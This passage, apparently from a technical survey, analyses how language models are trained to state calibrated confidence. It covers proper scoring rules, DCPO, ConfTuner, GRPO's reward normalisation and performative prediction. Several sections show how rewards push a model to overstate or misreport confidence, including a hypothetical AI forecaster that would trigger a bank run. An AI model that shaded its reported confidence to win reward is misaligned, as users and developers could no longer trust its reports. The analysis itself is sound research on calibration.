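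The mix keeps the stated confidence for A above that for B but halves the gap, so the model understates its accuracy on type A answers and overstates it on type B answers. The mix would not distort a blind predictor's confidence, because a blind predictor would state 0.70 with any of the three targets. Training on group accuracy would get it there with the least noise.

### The reward in the DCPO experiments

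The table assumes squared error, but the confidence reward in DCPO is −|c − t|, the negative absolute distance between the stated confidence and the mixed target. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not necessarily reward calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also classes absolute error as improper and includes it for contrast with the Brier, log and spherical rewards. The optimality theorem in the DCPO paper therefore does not apply to that paper's experiments.

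Under absolute error, the best report is the median of the target rather than its mean. After A, the target is 0.85 nine times in ten, so the best report is 0.85. After B, it is 0.35 six times in ten, so the best report is 0.35. For a blind predictor, the target is 0.85 with probability 0.70, so the best report is 0.85. The next table adds the other targets and the effect of real groups of eight, in which the model's own response counts towards q. These figures are again calculated for the invented example, and Ma and colleagues do not report them.

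| Target, scored by absolute error | Blind predictor | After A | After B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the single answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Group accuracy, exactly 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Group accuracy, groups of eight | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Equal mix, group accuracy exactly 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Equal mix, groups of eight | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.675 |

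Group accuracy is a much better target here than single-answer correctness, because absolute error is harmless when the target is already the probability. With groups of eight, group accuracy only estimates that probability. It can take only multiples of 1/8, and its median is 6/8, so the blind predictor outputs 0.75. The average of 0.70 in that row is a coincidence.

For the equal mix, absolute error does not give the question-level average that the theorem guarantees. Its values of 0.85 and 0.35 are still closer to the true 0.90 and 0.40 than the 0.80 and 0.55 that squared error gives, but this is luck. On any one question with a large group, absolute error leads to only two possible values. The model states λp(x) + 1 − λ if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and λp(x) if it is more likely wrong. If answers of type B were right 49% of the time, the model would state 0.37 after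 them, but at 51% it would state 0.87.

Ma and colleagues observe that single-answer correctness pushes a model towards extreme confidence, and they attribute this to the randomness of the labels. But a confidence of 0 or 1 minimizes expected absolute error, so a model trained with that loss would move to those values even with unlimited data. The loss can't be the only cause of extreme values, because Damani and colleagues' method, which uses the Brier score, also produced them in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

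Their argument about noise also has a problem. They prove that, with absolute error, replacing R with group accuracy reduces the variance of the loss derivative to zero, but the proof sets group accuracy equal to the true p(x). If a blind predictor reports 0.70, the accuracy of a real group of eight would be above that report 55% of the time and below it 45% of the time. The derivative is +1 or −1 depending on the side, so replacing R with group accuracy raises its variance from 0.84 to 0.99. With squared error, the variance of the derivative does fall, from 0.84 to 0.105. GRPO uses reward values rather than this derivative, and group accuracy makes those less variable under absolute error too, with a variance of about 0.008 instead of 0.034. The practical case for group accuracy therefore still holds, but not for the reason given in the proof.

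*Beyond Outcome Rewards* gives some evidence of what an improper score does in practice. The researchers replaced the Brier score with a version of the linear score, 2u − 1, where u is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Accuracy did not change in any comparison, but the models trained on the linear score always gave more extreme probabilities, as shown by the higher temperature (a correction factor that softens probabilities) they needed.

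The theorem therefore cannot explain DCPO's successes, although DCPO may still produce well-calibrated models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO themselves and compared each question's average confidence with its success rate, the two quantities that the theorem equates. The mean squared difference was 0.11 on mathematics benchmarks and 0.29 on benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge. Sampling noise accounts for some of this difference, since most questions had only four responses, but the two quantities are clearly far from equal.

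### What the mixed target preserves

Wang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture differently, to set confidence targets for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They replace the stated confidence in each of the model's own responses with a target t = λq + (1 − λ)R, then fine-tune the model on the edited responses. They estimate q from 50 responses to each question and again set λ to 0.5.

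They prove that this target preserves the question-level optimum under any strictly proper rule. A scoring rule grades outcomes of 0 and 1, so they first extend it to fractional targets by weighting the two losses:

S(c, t) = t·S(c, 1) + (1 − t)·S(c, 0)

The target t and R both have mean p(x). Because the extended loss is linear in t, the expected loss of any fixed c depends on t only through this mean, so it is the same as if the target were R. Its only minimum is therefore at c = p(x). The proposition covers squared error, because (c − t)² differs from the extended Brier score by t(1 − t), which does not depend on c. It does not cover absolute error against t, so it does not support the reward in DCPO.

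The words "any fixed c" limit the result to blind predictors, whereas Wang and colleagues' model states its confidence after the answer. In an appendix they work out the average target for a response with information h:

E[t | h] = α·p(h) + (1 − α)·p(x), where α = 1 − λ + λ/n

Here n is the number of responses used to estimate q. With 50 responses and λ = 0.5, α is 0.51, so the optimum in the example is 0.80 after A and 0.55 after B. The target pulls each answer's confidence almost halfway towards the question's success rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and present it as a trade-off for a target whose variance is 73% lower than that of R.

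Because α is positive, optimal confidence ranks answers to the same question correctly, but it may misrank answers to different questions. For example, an answer that is right 60% of the time, on a question where the model's expected accuracy is 0.90, has an optimal confidence of 0.75, while an answer that is right 70% of the time, on a question where expected accuracy is 0.30, has an optimal confidence of 0.50. A user who checks the least confident answers first would start with the more reliable one. A developer who can sample several responses per question could correct the bias, because the average confidence across those responses estimates p(x) and α is known.

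The proposition also does not closely match the training that Wang and colleagues carry out. They fine-tune with cross-entropy on tokens, the usual loss for teaching a model to reproduce text. The target is a string such as "0.85", and the loss is lowest when the model writes each string as often as it occurs in the training data after similar responses. In the example, the model would write 0.85 nine times in ten after A and 0.35 the rest of the time. The average stated confidence after A would still be 0.80, but each individual number need not be 0.80. Over all responses, answers with a stated confidence of 0.85 would be right 79% of the time, and those with 0.35 would be right 50% of the time.

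The training data also do not keep the proportions that the proposition assumes. About 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, since the model solved many questions every time or never. To make the model use the whole confidence scale, Wang and colleagues balanced the data, drawing 349 responses for each of 100 target values. This changes the share of correct responses within a question. If the example's two targets appeared equally often, their average would be 0.60 instead of 0.70. In their experiment on mathematics, balancing lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.142 but raised the Brier score slightly, from 0.166 to 0.173. It also raised the effective number of confidence values in use from about 3 to 30.

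### Experiments on the mixing weight

Both groups varied λ and found that equal weights worked best or nearly so. Ma and colleagues averaged their results over five mathematics benchmarks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,700 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, and averaged their results over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight λ on group accuracy | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Brier score, Wang and colleagues | AUROC, Wang and colleagues |
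|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single answer only) | 0.138 | 0.325 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.188 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.177 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.76 |
| 1 (group only) | 0.209 | 0.199 | 0.73 |

Wang and colleagues say they stop at a weight of 0.5 because, up to that point, every right answer has a target at least as high as that of any wrong answer, even to a different question. At 0.75, a right answer to a question the model solves 10% of the time gets a target of 0.325, while a wrong answer to one it solves 90% of the time gets 0.675.

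The poor ECE from training on group accuracy in DCPO is harder to explain, because a predictor that always stated p(x) would be perfectly calibrated, however little it distinguished between answers. On MATH-500, training on group accuracy gave the lowest ECE of the three DCPO variants, 0.038. But on the much harder AIME 2025 competition, its ECE was 0.433, against 0.141 for training on single answers. The optimum on the training questions does not predict this, so the model probably estimates its expected accuracy poorly on harder questions.

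Neither experiment with λ = 0 in the table combined single-answer correctness with a proper score on the stated number, so the results are not evidence against that target, which is the only one whose optimum is right for every answer. DCPO used absolute error, which made 0 and 1 the best reports. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning, the token loss is lowest when the model writes "1.00" with probability p(h) and "0.00" otherwise. This doubles the expected Brier score compared with stating p(h), from 0.15 to 0.30 in the example. A fair test of the targets would keep the Brier score as the reward and change only λ.

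## How training reaches or misses the optimum

When the target is the correctness of a single answer, a strictly proper score has its optimum at p(h), the chance that the answer is right given what the predictor can see. Strict propriety doesn't guarantee that training reaches this optimum. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, using a limited number of graded answers, and can stall, stop early or follow a distorted signal. The risk depends on the form of the confidence output and the training algorithm. We assume for now that the policy that produces the answers stays fixed.

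### A probe trained on recorded answers

A developer can have the model answer a few thousand questions, grade the answers, and store an activation vector t and a correctness value R for each answer. A linear probe predicts the probability of correctness as c = σ(v · t). Under the log score, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector v is (c − R)t, so gradient descent moves v by a small multiple of (R − c)t after each answer.

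Suppose the probe receives the same input for a set of answers, 90% of which are right. If its confidence output is 0.9, each right answer moves v by 0.1 units in one direction and each wrong answer moves it by 0.9 units in the other. Right answers are nine times as common, so the steps cancel on average and the confidence stays at 0.9.

The log loss is a convex function of v, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With small enough steps, it approaches the best linear probe for the recorded answers, but that probe's confidence may still be far from p(h). At the minimum, the average of (c − R)t is zero. If t includes a constant entry, this means that average confidence equals overall accuracy and that errors in confidence are uncorrelated with each activation. Both conditions can hold even when the confidence in individual answers is wrong.

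A probe with hidden layers can fit more complicated patterns but loses the convexity guarantee. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained one as a baseline in *Rewarding Doubt*, and it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 on TriviaQA.

### The tokenised Brier score

A model that writes its confidence as text computes a probability for each number it could write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train these probabilities directly. Their method takes the candidate tokens 0, 1, …, N, which stand for the confidences 0, 1/N, …, 1, and rescales the model's probabilities for them so that they add up to 1. Call the results q₀, …, q_N. The loss is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from these probabilities:

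ℓ(q, R) = Σ qᵢ (R − i/N)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score of token i is p(1 − p) + (i/N − p)², as for any stated confidence. The expected loss is therefore

E[ℓ] = p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ (i/N − p)²

This loss is linear in the token probabilities. Moving probability from one token to another changes the loss in proportion to the difference between their squared distances from p, regardless of the other tokens' probabilities. The loss falls whenever probability moves to a token nearer to p, so the loss is lowest when the nearest token has all the probability. With N = 100 and p = 0.667, that is the token 67. If p is halfway between two neighboring tokens, any split of the probability between them gives the same minimum loss. Li and colleagues' theorem omits this exception.

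The usual token loss for fine-tuning is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the target token. This loss is not linear in q, which is why Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model can give several different confidence values for the same kind of answer.

Linearity in q does not make training easy, because gradient descent acts on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into q. Write dᵢ for (R − i/N)² and d̄ for its average under q. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token i is

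qᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)

Suppose the answer is wrong. If the model splits its probability equally between "100" and "50", the derivative for "100" is 0.19. If it instead gives "100" a probability of 99% and "50" the other 1%, the derivative is only 0.007, so a model that almost always writes "100%" learns very slowly from a confident mistake.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 HotpotQA responses. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but its accuracy also fell, from 36.2% to 33.2%, so the policy changed slightly.

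A side experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the starting point can affect the result of training. They froze the model and trained only a new output layer, once from random weights and once from a copy of the model's own output weights. Both runs had the same optimum because they had the same loss, data and possible solutions, but the run from random weights reached an ECE of 0.087 and the run from copied weights reached 0.058. They attribute the further improvement from training the whole model to changes in the activations, which can come to hold more information about correctness.

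### Rewarding a sampled number

Reinforcement learning works from the numbers that a model actually writes. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, the model first answers the question. Then, with the question and answer as fixed input, it writes a whole number from 0 to 10, representing a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is the negative of the log score. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, called the critic, to predict each reward. PPO makes a number more likely if its reward exceeds the critic's prediction.

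A single reward carries little information about p, but over many similar answers the average reward for stating c is −L(c, p). With a Brier reward, the average reward over the numbers the model might write would equal the negative of ConfTuner's loss. ConfTuner calculates this average from the token probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning estimates it from samples and gets no information about numbers the model never writes.

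To keep the log score finite, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence to the range from ε to 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001. (Their printed formula clips only the low end, which would leave the penalty for a certain but wrong answer infinite. Their text clips both.) Write c′ for the clipped confidence. The expected loss is now L(c′, p), and its derivative with respect to c′ still has the sign of c′ − p. This leaves three cases:

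- If p is between ε and 1 − ε, the loss has its only minimum at c = p.
- If p is ε or less, the loss rises throughout the allowed range, so the best clipped value is ε. Every report from 0 to ε produces that value, including p itself.
- If p is 1 − ε or more, every report from 1 − ε to 1 is equally good for the same reason.

The clipped rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is not strictly proper, because it gives reports of 0.9995 and 1 the same score.

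With reports from 0 to 10, the coarseness of the scale matters more than the clipping. Under the log score, 10 has a lower expected loss than 9 only if p is above 0.978, while under the Brier score the threshold is 0.95. The best report under the log score is therefore 9 for an answer that is right 96% of the time.

On TriviaQA, the method reduced Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

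### The critic as a confidence estimate

PPO produces another confidence estimate as a by-product. At each token of the response, its critic predicts the final reward, with squared error as the loss. If the reward is R, this loss is the Brier score, and the optimal prediction is the probability of eventual success given the text so far. This optimum is p(x) before the first token of the response and p(h) after the last, where h includes the whole response.

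Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the critic's prediction at the final token. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into groups. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the critic's calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.560 for the confidence written by a model trained with ordinary PPO. The critic's error was 0.070 on AIME 2024 and 0.042 on AIME 2025, but far larger on factual questions, which were unlike the training problems.

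Within a response, the critic's prediction dropped when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction. Wu and colleagues therefore found the critic unsuitable for marking individual steps as doubtful. This behaviour is compatible with the critic's objective, since a mistake the critic can't detect doesn't change its best estimate of success.

The critic also has to predict the accuracy of a policy that changes during training. If the policy becomes more accurate, predictions that fitted the earlier policy are too low until the critic is updated to match.

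### How GRPO can turn a proper score into an improper one

GRPO has no critic. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division can ruin calibration even with a strictly proper reward.

The task is to predict the probability of an uncertain event, and the reward is again the negative of the log score. In the first experiment, 10,000 questions belong to 20 categories, each with its own true success rate. The "language model" is only a table that holds, for each category, the probabilities of stating 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The table can represent the right answer exactly, so limited capacity can't explain a failure to learn it.

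In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicts the results of a laboratory screen that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time. The model outputs a probability that turning down a given gene strongly affects a given pattern of activity in the cell. Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group.

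| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic data | AUROC, synthetic data | ECE, CRISPR data | AUROC, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy, counting forecasts above 0.5 as "yes", was nearly the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. On the CRISPR data, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training.

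To see the mechanism, let r(c, 1) and r(c, 0) be the rewards for stating c when the event does and does not happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards over the model's possible reports in those two cases. The true advantage of stating c is

A(c) = p·(r(c, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p)·(r(c, 0) − μ₀)

All members of a group forecast the same event, so they share one outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards is therefore about σ₁ if the event happens and σ₀ if it doesn't. For large groups, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, GRPO's average advantage is

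A_GRPO(c) ≈ p·(r(c, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)·(r(c, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

When the forecasts are mostly above one half, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, because a small change in a high forecast affects the reward more if the event does not happen. Dividing by σ₀ therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than dividing by σ₁ shrinks the reward for being right. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the division would only rescale the advantage.

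To illustrate the effect, suppose p = 0.7, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the group's three forecasts are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The next table gives each forecast's advantage, averaged over the two outcomes.

| Stated probability | Subtracting the mean only | Subtracting the mean and dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Subtracting the mean leaves the true probability with the highest advantage. After the division, 0.8 has the highest.

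The choice of proper score makes little difference. By the tangent formulas, a small increase in c changes the reward by (1 − c)w(c) per unit if the event happens and by −c·w(c) per unit if it doesn't. If the group's reports lie close to their mean m, with standard deviation s, then σ₁ is about (1 − m)w(m)s and σ₀ is about m·w(m)s. Substituting these into GRPO's advantage gives

A_GRPO(c) ≈ (2p − 1)(c − m)/s

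The weight w cancels, leaving the advantage that the linear score would give. Like absolute error, this advantage rewards moving c towards 1 whenever p is above one half, even if c is already too high. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that strictly proper rules in general would produce overconfidence under GRPO, but they left the question open. This calculation supports their suspicion for groups with closely spaced reports.

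Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They proved that when groups are large, GRPO trains towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast real events. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the model's probability scores but hardly changed how often its top choice was right.

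### When each answer has its own grade

When a model states confidence in its own answers, eight responses to one question can contain eight different answers, some right and some wrong, so the group does not share an outcome. In a very large group, whether any one answer is right barely affects the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by it therefore rescales every advantage for that question by about the same factor, which leaves the best confidence to report unchanged.

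*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a study of GRPO with other kinds of reward, explains that dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards gives extra weight to questions whose rewards vary little. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish two equally common questions, one that the model gets right 95% of the time and one that it gets right 50% of the time. The correct confidence for both is 0.725. Under the Brier score with large groups, the first question gets more than twice the weight of the second, and the optimum moves to about 0.81.

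Small groups bring back some of the original problem. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, 43% of its groups of eight contain only right answers. The rewards in such a group differ only because the stated confidences differ, perhaps by a few hundredths. The division stretches these reward differences to the size of the gap between right and wrong answers in a mixed group, so each group with only right answers pushes confidence up strongly, and groups with only wrong answers push it down in the same way.

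GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can also remove information that the reward should convey. Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold t given in the prompt. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t). The optimum is to answer exactly when the probability of being right is above t, but after training with GRPO the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold.

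*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives an explanation for this kind of failure. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, and a fraction k are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(1 − k)). Neither formula contains the penalty, so a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.9 counts no more than one at 0.5, although its penalty is nine times as large. The paper's remedy is again to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

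How much the division harms stated self-confidence still has to be measured. Bereket and Leskovec mention applying their work to stated self-confidence but did not test it. Wu and colleagues offer an indirect comparison of two models that write their own confidence, one trained with GRPO on a log-type reward and the other with PPO on a Brier-type reward. On BeyondAIME, the smoothed calibration error was 0.174 for the GRPO model and 0.177 for the PPO model, but on AIME 2024 the errors were 0.075 and 0.032. Because the models differ in both reward and algorithm, these figures can't isolate the effect of the division. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the division.

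### Calibration when the true probabilities are out of reach

A network that can't represent p(h) can't learn it, even from an undistorted training signal. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows what a proper loss can still guarantee in this case. The paper considers adjustments that depend only on the stated number, such as reporting 0.7 whenever the model states 0.9.

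Under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its confidence values lowers its expected loss. If answers with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time, then c is the best single number for that group. If they are right a different fraction of the time, reporting that fraction instead would lower the expected loss.

Real networks are at best close to this condition, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only smooth adjustments, which replace c by c + η(c), where η changes no faster than c does. They measure miscalibration as the largest average of (R − c)η(c) over all such functions with values between −1 and 1. Call this the smooth calibration error, and let the gap be the largest reduction in the Brier score that a smooth adjustment can achieve. Then

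(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

To prove the first inequality for any allowed η, let β be the average of (R − c)η(c). Expanding the square shows that adding βη(c) to each report c changes the Brier score by −2β² plus β² times the average of η². Because η² is at most 1, the score falls by at least β². Clipping the new reports to the range from 0 to 1 can only lower it further.

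If no smooth adjustment can reduce the Brier score by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. For the log score, Błasiok and colleagues apply the adjustments to the logit, and the same bound holds if none of them can reduce the score by more than 0.005. This guarantee is much weaker than c = p(h), since a model that always states its overall accuracy also meets it.

A linear probe can fail even this weaker test. In Błasiok and colleagues' example, positive and negative cases are equally common, and a single input is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive ones. The true probability of a positive case is 0 for inputs below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, fits a smooth curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability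 of about 0.81 for inputs just below 1, where the true probability is one half. The average gap between the stated and true probabilities is about 0.12. Adjusting the probe's output would reduce the loss, but no choice of its weights can produce that adjustment.

Deep networks can learn simple adjustments to their predictions with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network will already have made any that lower its loss. The loss on new data is the one that matters. Older image classifiers memorised small training sets, so adjusting their predictions could not lower the loss on the training images but could lower it a lot on other images.

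ECE gives a simple check on whether training has reached the optimum. Shifting every confidence in a group by the difference between the group's accuracy and its average confidence lowers the group's Brier score by the square of that difference. Doing this for every group lowers the overall Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. The last column of the next table gives this minimum reduction for ConfTuner on HotpotQA and Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA, their respective training datasets.

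| Method | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after | Further Brier reduction available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.79 | 0.011 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.72 | 0.177 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.86 | 0.009 |
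| Rewarding Doubt | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.89 | 0.017 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.91 | 0.022 |

Both methods came close to calibration on Llama, but ConfTuner remained far from it on Qwen2.5-7B, where a short table of corrections would lower the Brier score by at least 0.177. One possible cause is that a model learns slowly when it nearly always writes the same high number, but Li and colleagues do not report the token probabilities needed to check this. Qwen2.5-3B is the best in the table at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its ECE is still sizeable because the confidence values it gives are wrong. A developer can correct these values afterwards using held-out answers.

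If some error is unavoidable, a developer can choose a scoring rule that penalises errors in one direction more. The Brier, log and spherical scores have symmetric weights, but Tan and colleagues construct rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. One of these rewards has the weight w(t) = 1/(1 − t), which rises with confidence. Under this reward, if the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 gives an excess loss of 0.130 and stating 0.5 gives 0.047. All these rewards have their optimum at the true probability, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments the trained models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalised less.

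## What has to be independent of what

The results so far assume that the policy stays fixed while training changes the confidence output. In their proof, Ma and colleagues express this as the assumption that training optimises the confidence independently of the reasoning policy. This assumption combines at least six separate conditions. Some hold whenever a model writes its answer before its confidence, but others fail in any model that uses the same weights for both, including the one Ma and colleagues trained.

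### The stated number must not change the outcome

In his 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy considered a client who pays a weatherman. As McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the client takes an action i, the weather turns out to be j, and the client's payoff depends on both. The weatherman's pay should give him a reason to state his real probabilities. His forecast may well change what the client does, since that is why anyone would pay for it, but it can't change the weather. McCarthy listed this as an assumption in the 1956 paper, which Boeken and colleagues quote: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the client.

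A language model predicts whether its answer is right (R), as a forecaster predicts the weather. If the model writes its answer first and a program compares that answer with a stored solution, R is fixed before the model states its confidence. Using a language model as the grader could break the assumption that the stated confidence doesn't affect R, because the grader might read the confidence along with the answer and grade a doubtful answer more leniently when the confidence is high.

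Confidence stated before the answer is a different matter. A model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so a number at the start of the response becomes part of the input to the reasoning. After "95%" the model may pursue an argument to the end, and after "20%" it may hedge or give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a right answer after stating c is

f(c) = 0.5 + 0.4c

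A stated confidence is self-consistent if it is true once the model has stated it, so that c = f(c). Here that happens only at c = 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. The expected Brier score is

f(c)(1 − c)² + (1 − f(c))c² = 0.5 − 0.6c + 0.2c²

The derivative, −0.6 + 0.4c, is negative for every c up to 1, so the loss keeps falling past the self-consistent value.

| Stated confidence c | True probability f(c) | Loss from randomness, f(1 − f) | Loss from misreporting, (c − f)² | Expected Brier score |
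|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.122 |
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Stating 1 when the true probability of being right is 0.9 adds 0.010 to the expected loss, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.049. A developer might not mind, since accuracy rises too. On hard questions, the same incentive lowers accuracy. If the model's probability of being right when it states confidence c is f(c) = 0.1 + 0.4c, the self-consistent report is 0.167, but the expected loss is lowest at c = 0, where the model is right only 10% of the time.

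*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) covers this example under a model called drift, in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Chan proves that under drift no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast the best one, unless the honest forecast is 0, ½ or 1. The paper also studies reversion, in which an extreme forecast pulls the true probability back towards one half, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks certain to win. A language model might behave this way if stating 99% led it to skip its checks. If the undisturbed probability is 0.8, Chan's formula for reversion gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.73. The Brier score is lowest at a forecast of 0.68, where the true probability is 0.76, so the error can also be underconfidence.

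### How far the best report strays

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the same problem for any smooth f. For two outcomes, their main bound follows from one derivative. The expected loss is L(c, f(c)), and differentiating with respect to c gives

(c − f(c))·w(c) + f′(c)·(S(c, 1) − S(c, 0))

The first term is the usual pull towards the true probability. The second is what the model gains or loses by changing the outcome. By the tangent formulas, S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) equals H′(c). If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative there is zero, so

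|c − f(c)| = |f′(c)| · |H′(c)| / w(c)

If the best report is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is an upper limit on the error.

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is |f′(c)|·|c − ½|, so the stated confidence can be wrong by at most half the slope of f. In the example, the slope is 0.4, the limit is 0.2 and the actual error is 0.1. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope. In the example, the best report is then 0.94 and the true probability is 0.875, so the log score reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

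The formula also shows why an honest report is so rarely optimal. The left-hand side is zero at an honest report, so the formula can then hold only if f is flat at that point or H′(c) = 0. For the Brier score, H′ is zero only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an f whose only self-consistent report is that probability, but for which some other report scores better. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps at 0 or 1.

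The error depends on the ratio |H′|/w, so a developer could choose a rule that keeps this ratio small. For example, if H′(c) = −e^(Kc), the weight is K·e^(Kc), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most the slope divided by K. Limiting the error to 0.01 when the slope is 0.4 requires K = 40. But the weight then grows so fast that a small misreport near two thirds is penalized almost 800 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half, and a network trained on this loss would learn very little about the middle of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

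When several reports are self-consistent, an exponential rule also gives some of them a lower expected loss than others. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would make that number the actual probability of a run. The exponential rule above gives the lowest expected loss to the highest of these forecasts, so the AI would do best to announce 90% and probably set off a run. With three or more outcomes, as when a grader allows partial credit, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities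 was 0.10.

Changing the training procedure works better than changing the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a procedure that adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome probability fixed, then measures the probability again. In the example, a forecast of 0.5 makes the true probability 0.7, so the forecast moves to 0.7, then to 0.78, 0.812 and on towards 0.833. Fine-tuning on graded answers resembles this procedure, since the loss treats R as a fixed label. Reinforcement learning on a confidence written before the answer differs because it reinforces each number according to the reward that follows, including any reward that comes from the number's effect on the answer. It therefore pushes the confidence towards 1.

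Another option is Chan's audit, which adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the forecast and the undisturbed probability. If the expected penalty equals that squared distance, the best report in the example falls from 1 to 0.94. It falls to 0.833 only if the score is constant, so that the audit is the sole incentive. Chan concedes that nobody knows how to impose an audit on an algorithm, and that the penalty requires knowing the true probability.

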